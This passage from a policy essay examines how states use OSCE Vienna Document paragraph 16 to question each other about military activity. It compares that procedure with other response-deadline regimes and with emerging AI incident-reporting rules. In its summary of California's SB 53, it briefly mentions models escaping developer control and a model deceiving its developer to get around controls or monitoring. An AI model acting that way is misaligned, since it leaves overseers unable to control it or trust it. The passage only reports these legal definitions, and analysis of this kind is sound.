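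Belarus did not ask any of the seven for a meeting. It made a statement in a joint session of the Permanent Council and the FSC on 15 April, and the United States and France responded.

In a parallel exchange, Russia used the emergency procedure of 1991 on 21 April to question every NATO member. Hungary, which had just joined the alliance, answered two days later that responsibility for the crisis "lies with President Milosevic", the Yugoslav leader, and that he could stop the bombing by accepting the demands made of him. The reply dealt with blame and gave no information about aircraft or dates. When Russia asked Albania about activity on its territory, Albania replied that the Vienna Document contains no general duty "to report unusual military activities". That is correct, but paragraph 16 does require a state to explain an activity when asked.

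Russia also sent inspectors to Albania and to what is now North Macedonia in May. It complained that they could not enter areas with American troops, survey the sites from the air or hear briefings from American commanders. The host governments and NATO cited the "hostile environment". According to Lachowski, the American command feared that Russia would pass sensitive details to Yugoslavia. Germany found this argument unconvincing, and both Germany and Britain let their own commanders brief the Russians. Russia also claimed that NATO had more than 13,000 troops in North Macedonia, enough to require inviting observers. The observers came in July, after the campaign had ended.

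The legally binding CFE Treaty worked better. Russia asked to inspect the air base at Aviano in Italy, the main base for the bombing, and NATO let the inspectors in during the campaign. One case doesn't prove that treaties work better than political promises, but the difference is striking because the same governments were involved in the same war.

### Ukraine, 2014

Governments used the procedure far more in 2014 than in any other year, invoking paragraph 16 eighteen times after Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in Donbas. They held meetings of all participating states on 7, 17 and 30 April. The first dealt only with the activation of paragraph 16.3, according to the agenda in the OSCE's *54th Joint Meeting of the Forum for Security Cooperation*.

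Ukraine also hosted the first voluntary visit under paragraph 18. In March, 30 states sent 56 unarmed soldiers and civilians to look into unusual military activity, above all in Crimea. Simonet writes that the visitors could not dispel the concerns about the peninsula. They could still see conditions in the areas Kyiv controlled, which mattered because Russia was also accusing Ukraine of threatening behaviour.

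Inspections continued in both countries. Twenty-four states took part in 17 verification activities in Ukraine, and ten states took part in six in Russia. Russia was therefore still admitting inspectors while its neighbours questioned it, but in 2022 it no longer admitted them.

On 25 April irregular forces in Slavyansk, a town in eastern Ukraine, detained a German-led inspection team with Danish, Polish and Czech members, along with its Ukrainian escort. The captors held them until 3 May, so they were still prisoners during the third all-state meeting. No state could use paragraph 16 to question the captors, because the procedure works only between governments.

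Simonet concludes that the messages sent under the Vienna Document that year failed to deal properly with Crimea and eastern Ukraine. He adds that the document works, but only if the parties are willing to cooperate.

### No recorded use since February 2022

The public record appears to contain no request under paragraph 16 after the Baltic and Ukrainian ones of February 2022. Once Russia had invaded, asking it about unusual troop activity served little purpose. Russia had also announced that it would never take part again.

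Governments have instead turned to a different OSCE procedure, the Moscow Mechanism, which deals with human rights. According to the UK government's *Joint statement on the invocation of the OSCE Moscow Mechanism* (2026), participating states have invoked it five times in response to Russia's war after consulting Ukraine. Its missions have documented violations of international law and, in one report, the deportation of Ukrainian children. The governments that invoke it get a report whether or not Russia cooperates, whereas under paragraph 16 of the Vienna Document the factual answer has to come from the state being questioned.

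### Four measures of success

Whether the procedure works depends on what it is supposed to achieve. At least four results would be worth having:

- **A fear dispelled.** The asking state drops its concern because of what it has learned.
- **A movement changed.** Troops stop, leave or are reduced in number, and the questioning plausibly contributed.
- **A lie recorded.** The questioned state commits itself to a statement that others can later show to be false.
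- **Allies brought together.** Other states act with the asking state, or at least support it publicly.

| Case | Fear dispelled | Movement changed | Lie recorded | Allies brought together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and Italy, 1991 | No | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Hungary, 1991 | Briefly at most | No | No | Partly |
| Yugoslavia, 1992 | No | No | No | No |
| Belarus and Russia, 1999 | No | No | No | No |
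| Georgia and Russia, 2008 | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Ukraine crisis, 2014 | Partly | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Ukraine, 2021 | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Baltic states, 2022 | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Ukraine, 2022 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these scores are debatable. The 2021 case gets "doubtful" for movement because Russia announced a withdrawal, but it was partial and nothing connects it to the Vienna meetings. It gets "yes" for a recorded lie because Russia denied any significant activity in writing and its chief of staff then spoke of 300,000 troops. The Baltic case gets only "partly" because Belarus may not have known what Russia planned to do with the troops it was hosting.

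The procedure does worst on the first two measures, which its drafters cared about most. No case clearly shows that it reassured a worried government or led a state to pull back its forces. It has mostly been useful for the last two, keeping a record and rallying support, especially from 2014 onwards, when the states asking questions had many supporters and satellite images were easy to obtain.

### The cases nobody hears about

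The table may understate how well the procedure works. If a government receives a convincing reply, it has no reason to call a meeting, make a speech or brief a newspaper, so the public does not see the exchange. A neighbour may also settle the matter with a telephone call, which the other side may take more seriously because a formal request could follow. Or a general staff may announce an exercise that it would have kept quiet without the procedure. The table would not include any of these cases.

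The formal cases are also a biased sample. Dunay notes that governments can raise concerns in the Permanent Council at any time, and that many states prefer bilateral channels with Russia so that disagreements stay private. Easy problems are likely to be solved in one of these ways. In the cases that reach paragraph 16, the two governments already distrust each other, so the procedure tends to be used where it is most likely to fail.

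Any hidden successes are most likely to be found in 2014, when 18 requests led to only three all-state meetings. Most of the other requests evidently went no further, in some cases perhaps because the reply was good enough. But an asking state can also stop for other reasons. In 1992 Hungary used the emergency procedure to question Czechoslovakia about a dam on the Danube. It called the reply "completely unsatisfactory" but dropped the matter because its partners pressed it to settle the dispute elsewhere. Dunay adds that a government may stop once it has the attention of the other states, which may be all it wanted.

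Some quiet successes probably exist, but there are unlikely to be enough among formal requests to change the overall picture. Every formal request goes to all the other governments, so dozens of foreign ministries would have known about a string of successes, and their diplomats would have had good reason to mention it when defending the Vienna Document. The procedure's effect on governments that never had to be asked is much harder to estimate.

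### Testing Dunay's argument about planned aggression

Dunay argued in 2001 that the procedure's main weakness was that it could not be applied to "determined, malicious leaderships" that had already planned to break basic principles, rather than any flaw in its rules. Public exposure did not influence such leaders, so only measures backed by credible sanctions made sense. He thought the procedure might still be necessary in those cases, but not sufficient.

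The later cases mostly support his view. Russia was questioned twice within a year about troops near Ukraine and invaded anyway. The European Leadership Network (2025), a group of former officials and experts, says these tools were designed to prevent unintended escalation. Douglas (2025), in *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security*, says more directly that none of the agreed rules on openness and arms control was meant to prevent a war of aggression.

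But Dunay's dividing line seems slightly wrong. The NATO governments of 1999 were not malicious in his sense, and he did not think they were, yet questions from Belarus and Russia had no more effect on them than Austria's had on Belgrade. Belgrade and the NATO governments each had a settled aim. A government that has decided on a course and believes it is right will answer late, argue about blame or cite the safety of its troops, whether or not it is malicious.

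A state with a settled aim does not always keep its forces secret, either. During its second war in Chechnya, Russia reported 375 tanks, 2,210 armoured combat vehicles and about 46,000 troops in February 2000, after repeated requests from Western states. That June it showed representatives of 22 states two of its divisions in the North Caucasus. The figures apparently left out tens of thousands of internal security troops, and the war continued. Even so, Russia disclosed more then than it did in February 2022, when it said it was only holding exercises, perhaps because it had no surprise to protect in Chechnya.

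Dunay also argues that the procedure suits misunderstandings, but this has hardly been tested. The nearest case is Hungary in 1991, when the flights could have been pilots' errors. The talks produced a joint report and a calm atmosphere, but bombs later fell on Barcs. Perhaps the army had lost control of its pilots, in which case a promise from Belgrade gave little assurance. The argument remains plausible, but it rests more on the procedure's logic than on its record.

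Some cases fit neither half. A government may mass troops before deciding what to do with them, to see how its neighbour and the neighbour's friends react. Attention from dozens of states could then affect the decision. April 2021 may have been such a case, although only the people around President Putin would know.

Dunay was wrong to see "only a slim chance" that the procedure would play a role in the future. He had expected the number of possible troublemakers to keep shrinking, but more than 20 of the 30 or so known requests came after he wrote.

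### What a refusal is worth

Questioning a government that has already made up its mind can still be useful, because a refusal to answer is evidence. A state with an innocent explanation loses little by giving it, so other governments can reasonably become more worried when it doesn't.

How much more worried neighbouring states should be after a refusal depends on how often innocent states refuse. As an invented example, suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a build-up is preparation for an attack. If a state planning an attack would refuse to explain nine times out of ten, and a state that was only training would refuse three times out of ten, the neighbour should raise its estimate to about 43 per cent after a refusal.

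If a state refuses habitually, a refusal is much weaker evidence of an attack. With the same starting point, if the state would also refuse eight times out of ten when it is only training, the chance of an attack rises from 20 to just 22 per cent. Russia gave no real explanation in April 2021, and no invasion followed that spring. Anyone who remembered that had less reason to be alarmed by the same behaviour ten months later. A government that wants to hide an attack could first refuse several requests about harmless activity, though nothing shows that Russia did so deliberately.

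A refusal can also build support for the state that asked. About 40 states came to each of Ukraine's two-state meetings. The journals contain a long list of questions that Russia left unanswered, and diplomats could take that list to their capitals. It is hard to say how much the list helped, because the United States was publishing its own intelligence at the same time and the invasion did more than any meeting to unite Ukraine's supporters.

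Support also depends on which state is asking. In 1999 four of the seven governments that Belarus questioned missed the deadline, and hardly anyone took Belarus's side. Dunay doubts that Russia could have found 12 states to second a meeting that spring. A refusal is useful evidence to governments already inclined to listen, so the procedure gives an isolated state very little beyond the right to ask.

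### The Vienna Document in 2025 and 2026

Most states still apply the Vienna Document. Douglas, who interviewed military advisers and OSCE staff, sorts the participating States into three groups. The large majority report reliably. A second group, mainly NATO members bordering Russia, still formally takes part but withholds sensitive information from certain states. The third answers partially, selectively or not at all. The news site Mamul.am, citing the American Arms Control Association, reported that 50 states had sent their yearly data by February 2023.

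The breakdown began after the invasion, when Ukraine announced that it would stop reporting and other states stopped sharing information with Russia and Belarus. Russia blames other states. In *Statement by Mr. Oleg Bushuev*, Bushuev (2025), the deputy head of Russia's arms-control delegation, accuses Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands of declining to invite Russia to military contacts, and Czechia, Poland and Ukraine of marking documents as not for all participating States. He said Russia had therefore taken "countermeasures", including on the Vienna Document.

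The lack of current Russian data weakens Chapter III, although its text is unchanged. A neighbour cannot easily show that a Russian brigade has left its normal peacetime location, because it has to rely on old lists and satellite images, and Moscow can dispute both.

Inspections and visits still take place every week, mostly at the regional level and with little publicity. Douglas found that inspectors and military advisers value the system more than their political superiors do, some of whom consider it outdated. Since 2024 states have had a digital reporting tool that makes data errors easier to spot. But several governments have cut their verification staff, and experienced officers are leaving. Their successors have only known the OSCE in crisis. If a government needed to draft a request or judge a reply at short notice, it might have few people in the ministry who had ever seen one.

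The largest recent test of openness was Zapad 2025, the exercise Russia and Belarus held from 12 to 16 September 2025. Belarus notified all 56 other participating States in December 2024, according to *Set of measures taken by Belarus to make Zapad 2025 army exercise* (2025), by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. In August 2025 it invited observers from all of them. Bushuev says officials from 23 countries came, including the United States, Hungary and Türkiye, and that most NATO and EU members ignored the invitation. The Pentagon confirmed that American officers had attended, according to Euromaidan Press' *US military officers attend Zapad-2025 exercises in Belarus* (2025).

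Belarus was probably more open than it had to be. *A moderate demonstration of power* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, cites a Lithuanian intelligence estimate that 30,000 troops took part, 8,000 of them in Belarus. If that is right, the Belarusian part was below the 9,000 troops that require notice, and observers there could see only about a quarter of the exercise. The rest was Russia's responsibility. Russia made a statement about the exercise to the FSC beforehand, but the EU still called on both countries to comply fully with the Vienna Document. Bushuev replied that it would be "naive, to say the least" to expect Russia to act differently while Western states were breaking the rules.

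Bushuev also complained that Poland had told the OSCE that about 8,000 troops would take part in its exercise Iron Defender 2025, while a Polish deputy defence minister gave a figure of around 30,000 in an interview. The two figures may count different things, as governments have argued about every edition of Zapad. But Western delegations had held the same kind of gap against Russia in 2021, and it would have been a reasonable subject for a question. Bushuev raised it under "general statements" at a joint meeting of the Permanent Council and the FSC on 24 September, and did not use paragraph 16.

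The OSCE still meets but agrees on little. Douglas calls the ministerial meeting of December 2025 inconclusive. For its yearly security review conference, held in Vienna on 17 and 18 June 2026, the OSCE published *Counting weapons, building peace*, which presents arms inspections in the Western Balkans as proof that former enemies can verify each other's forces. Ministers meeting in Lugano on 3 and 4 December did not settle who would hold the next chair. Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026) reports that the states had agreed on a 2027 budget just before that meeting. The Conflict Prevention Centre should therefore have money to stay open next year, even if nobody has the authority to chair meetings there.

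## How other agreements set deadlines for an answer

Governments have also promised to answer questions on matters other than troop movements, under rules that differ on who may ask, how fast the reply must come and what happens if none does. The OSCE has the Berlin mechanism for emergencies, two linked procedures on human rights, a softer rule on hazardous military incidents and a list of voluntary measures on cyber security. Under the *International Health Regulations (2005)*, the World Health Organization (WHO) can question a government about a suspected outbreak. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, governments can question each other about banned weapons.

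| Procedure | Trigger | Who may ask | Time to answer | Who hears it next | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document, paragraph 16 | Unusual military activity | Any state alone | 48 hours | The two states, then all states | Meetings; advice if nobody objects |
| Berlin mechanism | Serious emergency | Any state alone; 12 more for a meeting | 48 hours | Permanent Council | Emergency meeting, perhaps a ministerial one |
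| OSCE human-rights procedures | Human-rights concern | Any state alone; 5 or 9 more to send experts without consent | 10 days | Permanent Council | Expert report |
| Health Regulations, Article 10 | Unofficial report of a possible international health emergency | WHO | 24 hours | WHO, then other states | WHO shares what it knows |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX | Doubt about compliance | Any state alone | 10 days | Executive Council, then all members | Inspection |
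| Vienna Document, paragraph 17 | Hazardous military incident | Any affected state | "Prompt" | FSC or yearly review meeting | Discussion |
| OSCE cyber measures | Tension over the use of computer networks | Any state | None | Nobody fixed | Nothing |

The deadline depends partly on how much the answer must contain. WHO asks for what the government already knows, so a day is enough. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must provide "information sufficient to answer the doubt" and explain how that information resolves the matter, which can mean collecting records from a factory.

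### Thirteen states or one

Under the Berlin mechanism, an emergency procedure from June 1991, a state can request a meeting about a breach of the principles of the Helsinki Final Act or a major disruption that endangers peace, security or stability. Twelve other states must second the request within 48 hours. The chair then schedules the meeting for at least 48 hours and at most three days after notifying all participating states.

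The meeting has one agenda item, worded as in the notice that called it, and should last no more than two days. Nobody can amend the item, so the questioned state cannot add its own complaints to the agenda, though its delegate can still raise them in a speech. Governments have not always kept to the two-day limit. According to the OSCE, a 1992 meeting on Bosnia and Herzegovina ran for six days alongside other CSCE meetings, and another in 1994 took three.

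Under the Berlin mechanism, an emergency meeting takes place a week after the first question if everyone uses the full time allowed and the asking state and the chair lose no time between steps. Under the Vienna Document, a state that goes straight to the all-state meeting gets it within 96 hours and doesn't need other states' support. The meeting must take place within 48 hours of the state's request, whereas the Berlin mechanism requires the chair to give at least 48 hours' notice.

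Governments used both procedures in the same week in 1991, when fighting broke out in Yugoslavia. Luxembourg started the Berlin mechanism a day after Austria sent its question under the Vienna Document, and its meeting opened two days after Austria's. Because so many governments were alarmed, finding twelve supporters took very little time. More also came of the Berlin meeting. It produced an offer of a CSCE mission to help the parties negotiate, and four more emergency meetings had been held by November.

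The requirement for supporters probably explains some of the difference in weight. A government that seconds an application has had to examine the case and endorse it. When a single state calls a meeting, the others know only that this state is worried, and the questioned government can describe the matter as a quarrel between neighbours. Ukraine made up for this in 2021 and 2022 by getting about 40 states to attend its two-state meetings, but it had to persuade them after sending its question.

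The drawback is that governments decide on political grounds whether to second an application. Dunay therefore thinks great powers are less likely to face an emergency meeting. A small state with a good case against a powerful one might find only eight supporters and get no meeting, whereas under the Vienna Document it would get one.

Under the Berlin mechanism, a state with enough supporters can get a meeting even when the other state's answer is very late. Azerbaijan invoked the mechanism on 6 April 1993 over the fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region of Azerbaijan. Armenia took two weeks to reply. Azerbaijan renewed its application, seventeen states seconded it, and the meeting took place on 26 April.

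The OSCE's list, which ends in June 2008, records five uses of the mechanism, the last by Russia in 1999. Governments have needed it less since they created the Permanent Council, which can discuss an emergency at almost any time without twelve governments having to second the request.

### Sending experts when the answer is poor

The OSCE's human-rights procedures are slower. One of them, the Vienna mechanism, was created at the Vienna conference in 1989 and is separate from the Vienna Document. Under it, any state may ask another about a human-rights case or situation, and the written reply is due within ten days. If the asking state wants a meeting, it should normally take place within a week.

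States used this procedure most before it had any deadline. The OSCE counted 115 requests for clarification between January 1989 and the adoption of the next human-rights document in Copenhagen in 1990, and another 17 cases that went further. In 1989, for example, sixteen countries asked about the arrest of the Czech playwright Václav Havel. Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz recounts in Friesendorf and Kartsonaki's *OSCE Insights* (2025) that the participating States introduced deadlines in Copenhagen and shortened them in Moscow in 1991. The OSCE recorded only three more requests between October 1990 and the Moscow meeting a year later. Governments evidently did not need a deadline to ask questions, and in 1989, as communist rule collapsed in eastern Europe, they had a lot to ask about.

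At the Moscow meeting they also agreed on the Moscow mechanism, which allows independent experts to investigate. It can start in several ways:

- A state may invite up to three experts to examine a problem on its own territory, either on its own initiative or because another state has suggested it.
- If the questioned state does not agree within ten days, or the experts' visit does not settle the matter, the asking state can have up to three rapporteurs appointed with the support of at least five others.
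- If a state sees a "particularly serious threat" to human-rights commitments in another country, it can have rapporteurs appointed at once with the support of at least nine others.

The questioned state doesn't have to consent to the last two. The rapporteurs have two weeks to write their report, and the questioned state then has two weeks to comment. The Permanent Council must put the report on its agenda but doesn't have to adopt it, so no state can use the consensus rule to suppress it.

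A state can still keep the experts out of its territory. In 1993 Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, refused them visas, and the mission failed. Turkmenistan did the same in 2003, after ten states had asked about the investigation of an attack on its president, but this time the rapporteur wrote a report without visiting. Benedek, the only expert in the Chechnya case in 2018 and the Belarus case in 2020, explains that experts can do this by interviewing victims and witnesses, drawing on the work of human-rights organisations, and checking these sources against satellite images and material published online.

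Governments have used the Moscow mechanism often since 2018, including twice in the first half of 2026. On 29 January, 24 states started it over Georgia. Georgian politicians made light of it, and Caucasus Watch's *OSCE Activates the Moscow Mechanism* (2026) quotes Shalva Papuashvili, the speaker of parliament, as saying, "Whatever mechanism they want, let them activate it." The report went ahead, and its recommendations included releasing people detained for political reasons and ending attempts to ban opposition parties, according to InterPressNews' *24 OSCE participating states issue joint statement*.

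The second case, on 14 May, concerned Russia's militarisation and indoctrination of Ukrainian children. Forty-one states started it after consulting Ukraine, and three experts presented their findings on 9 July, according to *Experts present Moscow Mechanism report on Ukrainian children to OSCE Permanent Council* (2026) by ODIHR, the OSCE's human-rights office. Russia refused to co-operate, the Ukrainian news site Babel reported in *The OSCE Moscow Mechanism has recognized that Russia's militarization of Ukrainian children* (2026).

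Russia and Belarus have justified their refusals by calling the Moscow mechanism outdated, while saying that they still recognise the older duty to answer questions. But when 41 states sent Russia questions under the older procedure in March 2024, it refused to answer those too. The prospect of an expert report therefore doesn't make a determined government reply, but the report still gives other governments an account of the facts.

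Experts would find a military build-up harder to investigate than a crackdown, whose victims can often talk to them from abroad. Satellite images would show that a brigade had moved, but few people outside the general staff could explain why. The procedure is also too slow for a military crisis. The 2026 experts reported eight weeks after states started it, and even the fast report on Ukraine in 2022 had a three-week deadline.

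### When an international body asks

Under the Health Regulations, if WHO learns from a source other than the government that an outbreak may have begun, it must ask the government to verify this. The government has 24 hours to send a first reply, or at least an acknowledgement, along with the public-health information it has available. It can therefore meet the deadline honestly before its laboratories have finished their tests. Each country has an office that WHO can reach at any time.

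WHO must also tell the government which reports it wants to verify. It may keep a report's source confidential only for a good reason, such as, presumably, protecting a doctor.

Article 10 contains no penalty for a late reply. Its main sanction comes at the next stage, when WHO offers to help assess the danger. If the government declines and the risk is serious enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states, while taking the government's views into account. The word was "may" before the text that WHO lists as current since 19 September 2025. The government also cannot prevent WHO from declaring an international emergency. If the government and WHO don't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General can decide after consulting a committee of experts.

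The best-known test of the 24-hour rule came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO asked China on 1 January 2020 about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and Chinese officials sent information on 3 January. The reply was late and didn't settle how dangerous the disease was, but it confirmed an outbreak of unknown cause, and WHO could tell other governments about it within days. Russia made no comparable admission about its troops in 2022.

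### Inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strictest rules. A state that doubts another's compliance can write to it directly or send its question through the Executive Council, a committee of member states. The Council must forward the question within 24 hours. Either way, the reply is due within ten days. If the reply is inadequate, the Council may have experts examine the available information. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the asking state can request a special session of all the members.

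The asking state can also request a challenge inspection, with or without asking a question first. International inspectors may then go to any site on the other state's territory. That state learns of the request at least 12 hours before they arrive. It can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and negotiate how much the inspectors see, but it has no right to turn them away. The Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three quarters of its members find it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither state takes part in that decision. In the OSCE, by contrast, a single objection can block a recommendation.

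No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty's inspections, confirmed this in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

States used the right to ask most prominently after the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent in 2020. In October 2021, 45 states put four questions to Russia. Russia met the deadline, responding two days later with a 235-page document and questions of its own, as Meier and Kelle (2021) describe in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The document contained correspondence, news articles and parliamentary questions from a German far-right party. The United Kingdom (2021) complained that Russia had "made no attempt to answer the four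 questions". The Russian Federation (2021) acknowledged that Britain, France, Germany and Sweden had answered its questions on time but called their replies "bereft of substance".

None of the 45 states went on to request an inspection. Finding evidence at a particular site more than a year after the poisoning would have been difficult, and requesting an inspection also carries risks under the treaty. The asking state must set out the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how its intelligence services work. The Council later reviews whether the request was an abuse and can consider making the asking state pay some of the cost. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspected state can claim to have been cleared.

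Governments also have milder options. OPCW teams have worked in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain under other arrangements, mostly in countries that wanted them there. A law-journal article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that the American-led coalition should have asked for an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. The coalition would have learned more from an inspection, but it also wanted to punish an attack.

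The right has also become harder to use at short notice. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had given it no information on the radio frequencies inspectors could use. An inspection that should begin within hours could easily be delayed at an airport.

A government answering a question about chemicals may need facts that only a private company has. Under the 2003 edition of the U.S. Code of Federal Regulations, companies have five working days to give the Department of Commerce the information it requires for an Article IX reply, which leaves officials a few days to write the answer. The Vienna Document needs no such rule because governments control their own armies.

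A proposed AI treaty borrows the ten-day limit but shortens it to five days. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, explains that digital developments can spread quickly and that even five days may be too long.

### Promises without a number

Paragraph 17 of the Vienna Document sets a softer rule for hazardous military incidents, such as a missile landing in the wrong country. An affected state may ask for clarification and should receive a prompt response. Governments can then discuss the matter in the FSC or at their yearly review of the document.

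Hungary cited this procedure after the bombing of Barcs in 1991, but the OSCE's 2008 list includes no documented use of it. Whoever compiled the list may have regarded Hungary's message as an ordinary protest. One reason to leave out a deadline is that a general staff may not know for days why a missile went astray. The WHO rule handles this difficulty better by setting a deadline for a first reply, which need only include the information available by then.

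The OSCE's cyber measures are weaker still. The participating States had agreed on sixteen by March 2016, all voluntary. Governments may, for example, consult each other when a cyber incident threatens to cause political or military tension, and name contact points for such cases. No state has to reply by a set time, and one that ignores a question breaks no promise, so other governments have little basis for objecting.

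### What makes an answer more likely

Governments can answer a neutral body more easily than a rival, because doing so concedes nothing to an opponent. Russia could dismiss Ukraine's questions as propaganda, and it treated the 45 states' questions about Navalny in much the same way. China had no such quarrel with WHO. Although China's one late reply is weak evidence, the reasoning holds for most governments. However, a neutral body depends on governments for money and access, so it may question them too gently.

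The prospect of an expert check helps most when the questioned state has a reasonable case. In June 1992 Russia invoked the Moscow mechanism against Estonia over its citizenship and language laws, and Estonia agreed to invite experts. An independent finding helped Estonia more than its own denial would have. A state with something to hide lacks this incentive, but it gains less by refusing if the experts will report anyway.

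A state also has less reason to stay silent if other states can take the next step without its consent and are willing to do so. Governments can easily request a mission of human-rights experts under the Moscow mechanism. They share the costs among ten or more states, need not disclose any intelligence and can expect a report within weeks. A state that requests a challenge inspection risks embarrassment if its suspicions are wrong. States have invoked the Moscow mechanism at least seventeen times, although its experts can't enter a country that denies them visas. They have never requested a challenge inspection, even though no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has the right to refuse one.

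## What governments can already ask about AI incidents

As of December 2026, no published agreement entitles a state to an answer from another state about an AI incident by a fixed deadline. Existing deadlines apply to companies, which must report certain incidents to the authorities in some of the places where they do business. Governments have only begun to set up channels for communicating with each other, and companies share information with one another voluntarily.

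### Reports from companies to governments

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. Its reporting section, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, says a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

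The 15-day report can be brief. On the state's form, the company gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of the model. The company may amend its report if it learns more.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
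- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Summaries of the law differ on the third. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds "major property damage", while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) mentions only death and bodily injury, as the statute does. Property damage counts only as part of a catastrophic risk, where the threshold is more than a billion dollars from a single incident. A developer would probably not have to report a model that escaped its control and wiped a small bank's records, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

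From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one occurred.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports. Companies that sign a voluntary 2025 code of practice promise a first report within two to fifteen days.

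| Rule | Who reports to whom | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California, imminent danger to people | Developer to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developer to the state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
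| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Signatory to the AI Office | 2 days |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | Signatory to the AI Office | 5 days |
| EU code, death of a person | Signatory to the AI Office | 10 days |
| EU code, other serious harm | Signatory to the AI Office | 15 days |

In every row, the deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, decides that it qualifies, or realises that its model was involved, so a company that investigates slowly gains time. Under the Vienna Document, the 48 hours run from the other government's question, so the state that has to answer cannot delay the start.

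Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission may also request information from the provider of a general-purpose model to check whether it is complying with the law. The request must set a period for the reply, and a company that supplies false or incomplete information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the existing rules on AI, this comes closest to paragraph 16 of the Vienna Document, which has no such penalty. The Commission can use it only to question companies that offer their models in the EU, so it could question an American developer about a product on sale in Paris but not the American government.

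### What a foreign government learns from these reports

Suppose a Californian company loses control of a model on 2 March, and the model disrupts the cranes at a Canadian port, injuring three dockers. The company discovers its part in this on 3 March and has until 18 March to report it. California's attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may then pass the report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the list doesn't include Canada. The state doesn't have to send the report to Washington, and before doing so officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity and national security. If a Canadian diplomat calls the State Department on 10 March, the officials there may know less about the incident than the company does.

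The public cannot obtain the report either, because SB 53 exempts it from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report, but it will contain only anonymised and combined information and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or American national security. Canada might be able to identify the incident at its port when the statistics are published the following year.

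Canada would know about the accident, but it would also need to know whether the model was still running, whether copies existed elsewhere and whether other ports were at risk. The company might have told California all of this within days.

The 24-hour rule could help a little. It requires a company to alert an authority "with jurisdiction" that suits the nature of the incident, and the clause doesn't limit this to American authorities. If the dockers were still in danger, the Canadian police would be a natural choice. That reading is untested, and a company in a hurry would more likely call the police in its own country.

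A foreign government learns least about the models that a company uses only internally. Companies often keep their newest systems internal for a while, and these may worry a rival state most. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the office must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know".

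The EU is better placed than Canada because it regulates the American companies directly. If the same accident happened in Rotterdam, the AI Office would expect a report from the company itself, and the Dutch government could learn of it through the EU. A country with a large market can get information by regulating the companies that want to sell there, but most countries cannot. Market regulation also gives any government little influence over developers that don't sell in its market, which might include state laboratories and military contractors.

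### What companies tell each other

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that found a way to make its own model give dangerous advice could warn the others before someone tried the same method on their models.

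This arrangement is useful to governments only indirectly. It is voluntary, its founders are all American, and no government has a seat in it. Its members also have no right to an answer from one another. A company that suspected another's model was behind an attack on its servers could call that company, go to the police or sue.

### The planned channel between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 the two governments agreed to resume them. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing can presumably see that too, so it has reason to be careful about what it says there.

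The idea of a channel for AI incidents became public on 20 September, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*). Bessent had been meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Six days later, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up such a channel.

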